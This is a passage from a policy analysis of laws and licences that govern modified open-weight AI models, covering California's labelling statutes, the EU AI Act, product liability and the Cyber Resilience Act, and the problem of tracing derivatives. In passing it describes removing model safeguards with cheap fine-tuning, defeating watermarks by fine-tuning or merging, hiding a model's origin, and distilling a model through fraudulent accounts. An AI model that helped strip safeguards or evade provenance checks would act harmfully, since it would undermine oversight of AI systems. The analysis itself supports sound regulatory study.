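| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | A new purpose or a substantial change | Only for transitional deadlines |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A change to the product that also changes its risks | Claims usually expire after ten years |
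| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial sale, or a substantial change | The maker's duty to fix flaws ends, but use stays lawful |
| UK offence on image generators | Making or adapting a tool to produce child abuse images | No |
| Open-weight licences | Usually the purpose, sometimes the user's size or a removed safeguard | Rarely |

California's law is the closest to the vehicle rules on tampering, because it applies when someone removes a required feature.

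### California's first rule: revoke the licence

California passed its AI Transparency Act, bill SB 942, in 2024. It applied to providers whose generative AI systems were publicly accessible in the state and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers had to hide a machine-readable label, called a latent disclosure, in the images, video and audio their systems created. The label had to give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

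The labelling duty does not cover text, so it does not apply to the company that fine-tuned Gemma to draft discharge letters, but it could apply to a company that fine-tuned an image generator to illustrate patient leaflets.

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) also covered systems that a provider licensed to someone else. The contract had to require the licensee to keep the system able to add labels. If the provider learned that a licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer add them, the provider had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the Act did not give the licensee a chance to restore the labels first. After the licence was revoked, the licensee had to stop using the system.

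Licensees would lose the licence if the system stopped adding the labels, which were a safeguard, even if they had only deleted the few lines of code that added them. They could retrain the system heavily or use a very old version as long as the labels still appeared.

This revocation rule was in force for only about two months. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026, and SB 1000 replaced the rule on 30 September.

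### SB 1000: notice, repair and reporting

California's SB 1000 took effect as soon as it was enacted. The final text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), requires a provider to tell licensees about their obligations when it grants a licence. The Act also requires further steps if the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies.

Suppose a developer licenses an image generator to a design studio, and the studio removes the labels. The developer finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

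1. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours later, the developer must either end the studio's authorisation to use the system or send it a notice. The notice must tell the studio that it is breaking the law and that the developer will have to report it to the state's Attorney General if it does not respond properly.
2. If the notice arrives at that deadline, the studio has 96 hours, until 9 a.m. the following Monday, to report back. By then it must have repaired the system or stopped using it and making it available, including any copies and modified versions.
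3. If the studio does not report, or admits that it has done neither, the developer must report it to the Attorney General. The Act sets no deadline for this last step.

The whole exchange can therefore take a week. A studio that restores the labels in time can keep its modified model, whereas under SB 942 it would have lost its licence.

SB 1000 states that these provisions do not require a developer to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" what licensees do. If a stranger downloads the weights and removes the labels on a private computer, the developer will probably never know, so the steps will never start. Even a developer who knows that an anonymous user has published an unlabelled derivative may be unable to identify the licensee it should notify.

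The duty to stop also depends on which option the developer chooses. An earlier draft expressly required licensees to stop after the developer ended their authorisation, but the final text imposes this duty only on a licensee who receives a notice. A developer that ends the authorisation instead would apparently have to rely on its contract or copyright to make the studio stop.

Anyone who violates the Act faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for AI providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices. Licensees aren't on that list, so a licensee studio that ignores a notice might owe $5,000 only once, unless it also counts as a provider.

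### Modifiers as providers

Someone who modifies a model is now much more likely to count as a provider. SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million users, so the Act covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The Act does not define how much someone has to change a model to have produced a new system. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an image generator and publishes the result could plausibly count as a provider.

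Such a person would have to ensure that the model labels its output, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks whether their system created or altered a file. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), notes that a provider may now direct users to someone else's tool if it meets the requirements. This makes compliance much easier for an individual, who might otherwise have had to run a public service for as long as the model was available.

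The Act imposes the same duties for old and new models. It mentions versions only in requiring the label to include "version information" about the system. This requirement could help an investigator find out which version produced an image, but it gives the developer no power to make anyone upgrade.

### Websites that host weights

From 1 January 2027, a website that offers model weights or source code for download may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the required labels. The California Legislature added this duty in AB 853, and SB 1000 left it unchanged. The duty applies whether or not the website charges and however many users it has. Hugging Face is the obvious example, and a university that offers its own models for download might also be covered.

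SB 1000 probably widened the duty indirectly. The labelling requirements previously applied only to providers with more than a million users, so a website had a good argument for ignoring models from smaller providers. That argument no longer holds, and a website that knows about an unlabelled image model from a single hobbyist may now have to remove it.

The duty could affect many older image models that lack labels, because neither bill exempts models released before the law. A website may keep an older model if someone adds compliant labels, but it must remove a model of any age if it knows that the labels are missing.

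How an open-weight model can comply is less clear. The Act requires a label that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but someone who has the weights can usually disable the code that adds it. The whole labelling requirement applies only as far as it is technically feasible, so a court could decide that a removable label is the best an open-weight developer can do, and that the model complies. If the court decided otherwise, websites could struggle to host any open-weight image generator lawfully.

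### The dispute over irrevocable licences

The notice option in SB 1000 followed an argument about open-source licences. In June 2026 the bill still required providers to end a licensee's authorisation within 72 hours and to include a term in their licences allowing them to do so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis for that month's hearing, described the wording as an attempt to fit common licensing practice. It listed no formal opposition, but TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill made model developers police their customers.

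Later that month GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, which lets programmers build on someone else's work knowing that its author cannot later withdraw permission. A law that required developers to withdraw permission, they said, would make these licences unusable for AI systems and create uncertainty for everyone further along the supply chain.

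The coalition also considered revocation unnecessary, because the Act already applies directly to people who modify and deploy AI systems. It preferred the approach in the EU's code of practice on AI transparency. According to GitHub, under that code an open-source developer can meet its responsibility to later users by describing good practice in the model's documentation.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit organisation that supports free software, disagreed strongly. In its reply, *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) argued that the dispute was largely irrelevant because the AI systems in wide public use are not free software. Their providers run them on private servers with secret code. Kühn added that GitHub had not named any system whose distribution the bill would prevent.

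Kühn's other arguments concern how the licences work. Permissive licences, such as MIT, are irrevocable, but they let people who redistribute the software add terms of their own. A company could therefore release a model under the MIT licence with an extra term that satisfied California. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require people who distribute modified versions to keep them under the same licence. The GPL already ends for anyone who breaks its terms. It also forbids people to distribute the program at all if they cannot satisfy both the GPL and another legal obligation.

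The first argument is strong for hosted services such as ChatGPT but weaker for open-weight models. Chae and colleagues found that most of the popular models they examined had permissive open-source licences. Black Forest Labs released the weights of an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell, under the Apache 2.0 licence in 2024. That licence is irrevocable, and the bill would have applied to the model.

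The extra-terms argument works only for future releases. A developer can add a revocation term to the licence for its next model, but not to copies people already hold under plain Apache or MIT terms. With that term, the next model would also lack the lasting permission that the coalition wanted to protect. The GPL argument is right that the licence ends when someone breaks its terms, but that is different from a developer ending it because someone broke a California labelling law. Few of the most popular models use the GPL anyway.

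WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, found Kühn persuasive and asked legislators to keep revocation. It argued in its letter that once a licensee has removed the labels, the developer's own compliance protects no one and ending the licence is the only tool left. If some AI images carry labels and others do not, people may learn to distrust all labels. This concern is reasonable, but WITNESS overstated the need for revocation because, as the coalition had pointed out, the state can act directly against a modifier who breaks the law.

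Under the final text, a developer who used an irrevocable licence can send a notice and leave the licence in place, which removes most of the conflict the coalition described. The licensee must still repair the model or stop using it, whatever the licence allows. California's statute therefore limits an irrevocable permission, as a version limit would, but only until the licensee restores the missing safeguard.

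The result also largely fits the principle that duties should reflect what a person actually knows and controls, which Slater (2026) draws from recent state laws in *Supporting Openness & Safety*. Slater describes how California revised another law, on checking computer users' ages, to exempt people who distribute operating systems under licences that let others copy, redistribute and modify them. SB 1000 has no such exemption for openly licensed AI models.

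### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

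Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier usually becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification, for example the data used for fine-tuning.

The test can be applied to the version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, which Google trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Multiplying weights by tokens by six, a common estimate of training compute, gives roughly 8.6 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is about 2.9 × 10²³.

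If the discharge-letter company fine-tunes all the weights on 100,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times, it trains on 300 million tokens. This takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/13,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train the model on four trillion tokens.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original developer used, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, where 10²³ is the level they use to identify general-purpose models. The company's fine-tuning would still be about 1,500 times too small to reach this threshold. For models with systemic risk, the corresponding threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

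These thresholds exempt almost all modifiers from the paperwork, but they are a poor measure of danger. Guo and colleagues weakened models' refusals with only 100 harmless examples. Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards is also unlikely to need anything near a third of the computing used to train it. The Act's model rules would not treat either modifier as a new provider, but they could treat a company as one if it used a lot of computing to make a model safer.

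The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This group includes the first three generations of Gemma, but Gemma 4 had to comply from its release. The Act therefore gives older models more time, which is the opposite of what a version limit would do.

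### New purposes and high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for complete AI systems. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts their own name on it, can take over the provider's duties. So can anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A tool that only turns a doctor's notes into a discharge letter may well fall outside the high-risk category. If the company adapted it to recommend treatment, the tool could become a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and the AI Act would then class it as high-risk. The company would have to manage the tool's risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The rules depend on a product's purpose, so they could differ between the two products even if both used the same version of Gemma.

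The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices and similar products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the date to August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A hospital could keep using an old system unchanged, but a major modification would bring it under the current rules. Under U.S. vehicle law, by contrast, most changes are judged against the standards for the vehicle's model year.

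### Liability for modified products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injuries and certain other losses caused by defective products, and for the first time it expressly includes software. It does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity.

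Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, then sells it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and if it also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

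Removing a safeguard could meet this test even if it took only a few minutes of training, while extensive fine-tuning might not if the original maker had foreseen the change and the risk stayed the same. The Directive therefore deals with small but dangerous changes better than the AI Act's computing threshold does, although it applies only after someone has been harmed.

If the discharge-letter product invents a drug dose and a patient is injured, the company cannot escape liability merely because Google trained the original model, since the company sells the finished product under its own name. Anyone who modifies a product has a defence if the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. This could be hard to prove for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the new task.

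Under the Directive, a manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that results from a missing safety update, if providing the update was within its control. The Directive does not require anyone to issue updates or to stop using a product that lacks them. It only makes neglecting a product that can still injure people more expensive.

Claims generally expire ten years after the product was placed on the market, or after 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period, so someone who substantially modified a nine-year-old program could face claims for another ten years.

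### Support periods in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals most directly with the end of support. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, with exceptions such as medical devices. As Slater notes, it largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and sets lighter duties for some organisations that maintain such software. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

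A maker must then handle vulnerabilities throughout a declared support period, which must last at least five years unless people can be expected to use the product for less time. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support will end. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later.

These duties bind the maker, so after support ends, a customer may keep running the product and a programmer may still modify it. The Act also lets makers keep public archives of old versions if they clearly warn users about the risks of unsupported software.

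One provision comes closer to favouring new versions by letting a maker that has released several substantially modified versions of a program fix vulnerabilities in only the latest one. This is allowed only if users of earlier versions can upgrade free of charge and without extra costs to adapt their hardware or software. A company that had to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on a new model could argue that this condition was not met. If that argument succeeded, the maker would have to keep fixing the older version until its support period ended.

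Anyone else who substantially modifies a covered product and puts it on the market takes on the maker's duties, at least for the part the change affects. A change is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. As in the AI Act, products sold before the main rules begin are mostly exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later.

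The Act defines software as computer code, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a file of weights on its own. It applies more clearly to a commercial program that includes a model. Even then, the Act concerns cybersecurity, so it would cover a flaw that let an intruder read patient records but not a tendency to invent drug doses.

The five-year minimum suggests what a legislature might consider a reasonable support period for software. If Google had to support every Gemma model for that long, a version limit would not yet exclude any of them.

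### The UK offence

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool made or adapted to create sexual images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The offence expressly covers adaptation, so it applies to someone who fine-tunes an ordinary image generator for this purpose. It also covers possession, so a person can commit the offence without publishing the model or generating an image. The definition includes information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover a file of weights.

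The definition depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted the tool, so it does not cover an ordinary image generator merely because someone could misuse it. The U.S. ban on defeat devices similarly depends on a part's main effect. A model adapted for the prohibited purpose is equally illegal regardless of the parent model's age or whether its developer still supports it.

A broad ban on abuse images can also obstruct safety work, because testers may commit a crime if the model they are checking produces one. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce such images. A version limit would need a similar exception for researchers who study old models.

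### Pending bills in the U.S. Congress

Three major federal proposals concern the most advanced AI models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. They would not override stronger state laws, so California could keep its labelling rules.

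The rules Transformer describes depend on how advanced or dangerous a model is, not on whether its developer supports it. Their effect on people who modify models would depend largely on when a modified version counts as a separate model. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Requiring separate approval for every fine-tuned copy could leave the regulator with thousands of applications for minor changes, but exempting all copies would allow someone to remove the safeguards from an approved model and publish it without review.

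The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a company fine-tuned an open-weight model to run as an agent and the agent damaged another firm's systems, a court would have to decide whether "developer" meant the company, the original developer or both. Original developers would have a strong reason to stop publishing weights if they were liable for every derivative. But if only the modifier were liable, the victim might have a claim against an individual who cannot pay.

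### Restrictions in licences

Developers began restricting modified models through licences before legislatures did. Most of these restrictions limit what the models may be used for. The first Stable Diffusion licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its use restrictions. Meta's Llama licences require users to follow a policy that prohibits military use, among other things. Other developers publish weights only for research or non-commercial use.

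Some licence terms depend on who the user is. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released a given Llama version need separate permission to use it. Meta also did not license its Llama 4 models to individuals or companies based in the EU, although they may use products that contain them.

The 2025 version of Nvidia's Open Model License included a term that worked much like a tampering ban. Users automatically lost their rights under the licence if they disabled or weakened a model's safety guardrail without a substantially similar replacement suited to their use. The term applied regardless of the model's age or how much computing the change had used.

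The first Stable Diffusion and Gemma licences come closest to a version limit, because they include a duty to use the latest version. Later licences dropped this duty, but the Stable Diffusion clause still applies to models that people received under the original licence. The clause is unclear about whether "latest version" means the last small update to the same model or a later generation with a different design and terms. It also reserves a right to restrict misuse of the model "remotely or otherwise", but a developer cannot do this to a downloaded copy.

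### Have developers enforced these terms?

No court appears to have enforced a use restriction or a latest-version clause against someone who modified an open-weight model. The terms may still have had an effect. Developers may have settled disputes privately, and large companies in particular are likely to follow a licence that their lawyers have read.

A developer may be able to do little when someone breaks its policy on how its models are used. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the military, had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not withdraw the weights the researchers already had.

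Developers have had more success asking websites to remove material. In March 2023, after the first LLaMA weights leaked, Meta used a copyright notice to get GitHub to take down a program that helped people download them. That dispute was about unauthorised distribution of a model Meta had shared only with approved researchers. It did not test whether a developer can forbid people from modifying weights it has released to everyone.

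The legal basis for such a ban is also uncertain. Copyright normally protects works with a human author, and a court might decide that weights do not qualify because an automated training process produced them. The licence could still bind people who accepted it as a contract, but it would be much harder to enforce against someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to it. By contrast, a statute applies to people regardless of how they obtained their copy.

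## Can such a rule be enforced once anyone can download the weights?

A version limit could change which models most companies use, but it could not take old models out of circulation. Anyone who has the weights can copy them without limit, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that copies sit on public websites and on torrent networks, where people pass files directly to one another. A company that has downloaded a model can run it in a data centre with no internet connection, so a regulator has little chance of identifying it. Compressed models also run on home computers with programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. Gomes points out that this moves their use out of the cloud, where it could be monitored.

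An enforcer would therefore have to act through the organisations that modifiers and their customers depend on.

### Developers

Only the developer knows for certain which versions it supports. Others would need a public list of supported versions and the dates when support ends to comply with a version limit, so the law would first have to make developers publish one. It could also make them remove expired versions from their own pages.

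The enforcer would need to know whether a developer actually supports the versions it lists, because a developer that wanted people to keep using its old models could list every version as supported and fix nothing. A modifier could get an expired version from someone other than the developer. A foreign developer might not publish a list at all, and many popular open-weight models, including Qwen and Kimi, come from Chinese companies.

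Developers could keep more control over future models by releasing them differently. Casper and colleagues describe split deployment, in which the user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer could then disable a version by switching off the server. But exchanging data with the server slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Another method, hardware locking, ties a model to particular secure chips and may be too expensive for smaller developers. Neither method works on weights that are already public. Casper and colleagues treat both as steps before a full release, because people cannot independently run a model released in either way.

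### Hosting platforms

A hosting platform can delete an expired model and refuse new uploads of it. This is simple when the file keeps its original name, but to catch a derivative, the platform would have to know which version of the parent model it came from. Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Casper and colleagues note that such platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their content policies.

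Someone who modifies a model could rename it, not disclose which model it was based on, or upload it to a website in another country. Publishing only an adapter would also make detection harder, because an adapter contains none of the original model's weights, which users can get elsewhere.

A statute could limit the platform's duty to models it knows are unlawful, as California does for unlabelled image generators. A U.S. law would have to state the duty explicitly. The government lost its case against eBay partly because the court held that a marketplace does not sell what others list.

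### Cloud providers

Cloud companies that offer models as a ready-made service choose the models themselves, so an enforcer would only need to read their catalogues. These companies could also withdraw an expired version from every customer on the same day. Developers can deal with large hosts individually because there are few of them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

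Other customers rent computers and install their own model. The cloud company knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but usually not which model they run. To find out, it would have to trust what customers declare or inspect their files, which a hospital with patient records on the same machines would probably refuse to allow.

Governments have so far concentrated on identifying the customer. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a U.S. rule of November 2026 requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China and Russia to identify their end users. A data centre could comply with this rule without knowing whether a customer runs Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

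Customers can also defeat identity checks. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to stop them, while a cloud company would have much less reason to look for a paying customer's outdated model. People who modify models on their own computers don't use the cloud at all.

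Gomes proposes building the checks into the chips, which could record training runs and limit work that has no such record. The checks could eventually cover private data centres too. But Gomes acknowledges that older chips lack the feature and that such a system raises problems of scale and civil liberties.

### Businesses that deploy models

A business that puts a model into a product has customers, bank accounts and employees, so an enforcer can find it and fine it. But the enforcer still has to learn which model the product uses, and customers often see only a brand name. For example, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the Composer 2 model in the coding tool Cursor was built on a version of Kimi.

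Under the plan in that article, U.S. companies would state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from relying on the models and make a new restriction unnecessary, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. A version limit could require a similar statement giving the model's version and the date its support ends.

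A firm could lie about its model's origin or argue that its own training had produced a new model. Thomson Reuters, for instance, describes the Qwen model it uses as "substantially retrained". Tom's Hardware notes that companies routinely fine-tune models, compress them or train new ones on their output, which makes it hard to say where the original ends. A statute would need to define "derivative" in a way that covers these cases.

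However, as well as examining the model, an investigator with legal powers could trace its origin by questioning the engineers and demanding download logs, training records and invoices, much as EPA used the sales records of companies that sold delete tunes. Falsifying all of this would be risky for a company with many employees, but one person working at home may keep no records.

### App stores and payment services

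App stores can remove a product, and payment companies can stop its maker from collecting money. Tom's Hardware reports that people can get around a national block on a model's website with a virtual private network, which hides their location, but that limits on app availability and payments remain effective.

An app store could scan an app for weights stored inside it. If the app sends requests to a server instead, the store cannot see which model processes them, and the developer can change the model after the store has approved the app. A payment company knows even less, since its records show a merchant and an amount. Both would have to rely on a regulator's list of offenders.

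A modifier could avoid app stores by offering the product through a web browser, and avoid payment services by taking cryptocurrency. Someone who gives a modified model away needs neither. These companies could therefore help punish a commercial offender that a regulator had already identified, but they would find few offenders themselves.

### What a modifier's own records can prove

Most of these checks depend on knowing which version a derivative came from. The simplest evidence is the modifier's own statement. Models on Hugging Face usually have a model card, a documentation page with a structured header where the modifier can name the parent model.

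These records are incomplete. Of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined in January 2026, 498 had a model card, but only 425 stated a licence, which is much simpler to report than a model's ancestry. The more popular models in this group were no better documented than the others. The records also have gaps where developers don't disclose that they trained a model on another model's output.

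The legal position can be unclear even when a declaration is honest. DeepSeek made some smaller models by training other developers' models on the output of its own, and Chae and colleagues note that these are subject to both the MIT licence and the licences of the original models. Under a version limit, an enforcer would have to decide which developer's support counted.

A file hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, gives firmer evidence about exact copies. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing even one weight produces a different one. A platform could compare the hash of each upload with a list of hashes for expired versions, which would catch renamed copies with very little computation. But the hashes no longer match once someone fine-tunes the model, compresses it, or converts it to another file format.

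A signed record can link a modified model to the original. Whoever modifies the model lists the hashes of both models, the changes and the date, then signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check that the holder of the key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. If an independent service also stamped the date, the discharge-letter company could prove that it fine-tuned Gemma before support ended.

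The signature does not prove that the record is true, because a modifier can sign a false one. Casper and colleagues describe "proof of training" methods that would let a developer prove mathematically how it trained a model, but these currently take far too much computing for models with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data.

### Comparing weights and outputs

If the modifier provides no reliable record, an enforcer can look for evidence in the model itself. Some developers could make this easier with a watermark, a hidden feature that identifies the model. The watermark might be an unusual answer to a secret prompt or a faint pattern across the weights.

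Watermarks often fail when people modify the model. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which watermarks meant to identify an output's source could become undetectable after fine-tuning, compression, merging, or pruning (removing some of the weights). Some patterns in the weights last longer, but people can defeat them by combining several changes or by training a new model on the old one's output. Researchers also lack a standard test of how well watermarks survive realistic combinations of changes.

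If a model version was released without a watermark, its developer cannot add one to copies people have already downloaded. This is a particular problem for a version limit, because such a limit applies to old versions. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or other provenance methods in the technical reports of 16 prominent model families, although some developers may use such methods without reporting it.

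Statistical comparison of weights can help identify a modified model even if the original developer did nothing in advance to make it traceable. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative remains much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. Researchers in 2025 used these similarities to reconstruct family trees of models from the weights alone, and others developed tests of whether two models had been trained independently.

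Comparing two models takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models to add each day. Enforcing a version limit would take fewer comparisons, because a platform could compare each upload with only the expired versions.

Methods that trace a model's origin by comparing weights mostly assume a single parent, so they handle merged models poorly. They also work poorly when models have different designs or when a modifier deliberately hides a model's origin, and they have difficulty measuring how much each parent contributed. A newer method compares outputs instead, which may help when the designs differ and would let an enforcer test a hosted product without access to its weights. However, two models can also give similar outputs because both learned from a third model's answers.

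Derivatives of different versions in the same model family are also hard to tell apart. Suppose a developer trains version 1.0 further to make version 1.1, then ends support for 1.0. A derivative of either version is related to both, so a test for shared ancestry cannot separate the lawful derivative from the unlawful one. The enforcer would have to measure which version is closer. A modifier could blur the answer by adding the changes from an old derivative to the newer version, and it is unclear whether the result would be unlawful. Researchers have transferred changes this way between Llama 3.0 and 3.1.

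If a test wrongly flagged one in every thousand unrelated models, a search of two million could flag about 2,000 models whose modifiers had done nothing wrong. The test would also be more likely to miss people who had skilfully hidden a model's origin. A match is therefore a good reason to ask a modifier for records, but a poor basis for an automatic penalty.

### What export controls can and cannot do

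Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technology to foreign countries or people. They work best before anyone publishes a model's weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the Biden administration introduced a control on the weights of certain closed models in January 2025 but excluded models whose weights were public. The government rescinded the rule that May.

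A government can restrict a hosted model very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have switched the models off.

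Officials have also threatened to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts what U.S. firms may supply to a listed company. Stout explains that a listing does not stop anyone in the United States from downloading the company's public models, and that freely published software generally falls outside U.S. export rules. A ban could instead rely on the president's emergency economic powers, but the law granting those powers exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout therefore expects restrictions on services and transactions to have the best chance in court. Constitutional objections could also arise.

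Export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. Smugglers evade controls on physical goods too. Gomes cites a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

A government can still restrict chips, the rental of computing power abroad, and the release of unpublished models. Sharma reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models. These controls would reduce future downloads but leave existing copies in use.

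Export controls are poorly suited to enforcing a version limit because a U.S. company that modifies an expired model for U.S. customers exports nothing. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, similarly argues that controls on open models would do little about misuse at home while forcing developers to identify everyone who downloads a model.

### Companies and private copies

Supporters of restrictions can accept that private copies will survive. A state could still stop companies from selling, hosting or relying on unapproved models, and most people use AI through companies. If large hosts dropped a version and hospitals refused to buy products based on it, its remaining users would mainly be enthusiasts, researchers and people willing to break the law.

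The U.S. government already places similar limits on its own purchasing, and Sharma observes that every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has enacted works this way. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and other covered companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Contractors may not use these systems either, as the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains. The defence secretary can grant exceptions for purposes including research and evaluation.

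Two proposals would cover modified models more directly. A Senate draft of the next defence act would extend the ban to models substantially derived from restricted ones by fine-tuning, compression, merging or training on their output. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model, even if an American company wrote the software. Zhou (2026) expects that such rules may lead government suppliers to use fewer Chinese models in general (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

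A government could put a limit on model versions in its contracts, much as existing measures restrict models by who built them. Suppliers would have to certify which version they use, and could lose the contract if they certify falsely. The limit seems likely to affect the private market too, because a supplier that sells to both the government and private customers may not want to maintain two versions of its product.

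Opponents reply that bans push people towards foreign hosts and hidden use. Gomes argues that restricting models without offering supervised alternatives moves activity to places where nobody can audit it. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that some employees break workplace bans, but not how many obey them, because an organisation counts even if it only suspects a few employees.

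Individuals and small firms can realistically avoid the rule by using foreign hosts. This option is less useful to a hospital, which may be unable to send patient records abroad and would have to explain the arrangement to its auditors. A multinational company could run an expired model through a foreign subsidiary, but Tom's Hardware notes that customer checks at cloud providers can hinder this.

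Astral Codex Ten reports that the usual slogan against bans on open-weight AI is "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". This objection applies more strongly to a ban on all open-weight models than to a version limit, under which law-abiding people could still download newer models and use them for defence. They would also have less reason to use hidden channels if a supported model did the same job on the same hardware at a similar cost.

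Replacing a product's model can be expensive, however, and a version limit would require companies to do it repeatedly. When the United States ordered rural telephone networks to remove Chinese equipment, Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion. Sharma reports that the work was still unfinished six years later. Changing a model is usually much cheaper than replacing a radio mast, but telephone companies knew where their masts were, while many firms would first have to find out which models their software contains.

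### Determined criminals and ordinary firms

A version limit would hardly affect a determined criminal. Someone who plans to break into a company's network is already willing to commit a serious crime, and can keep an expired model on a private computer. A supported model with its safeguards removed would probably work at least as well. Prosecutors might be able to add a charge after an arrest, but laws against hacking and fraud already cover the harm.

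The effect on casual offenders could be somewhat larger. If an old model disappeared from the main platforms, people with little skill or patience might give up, unless a supported model also met their needs.

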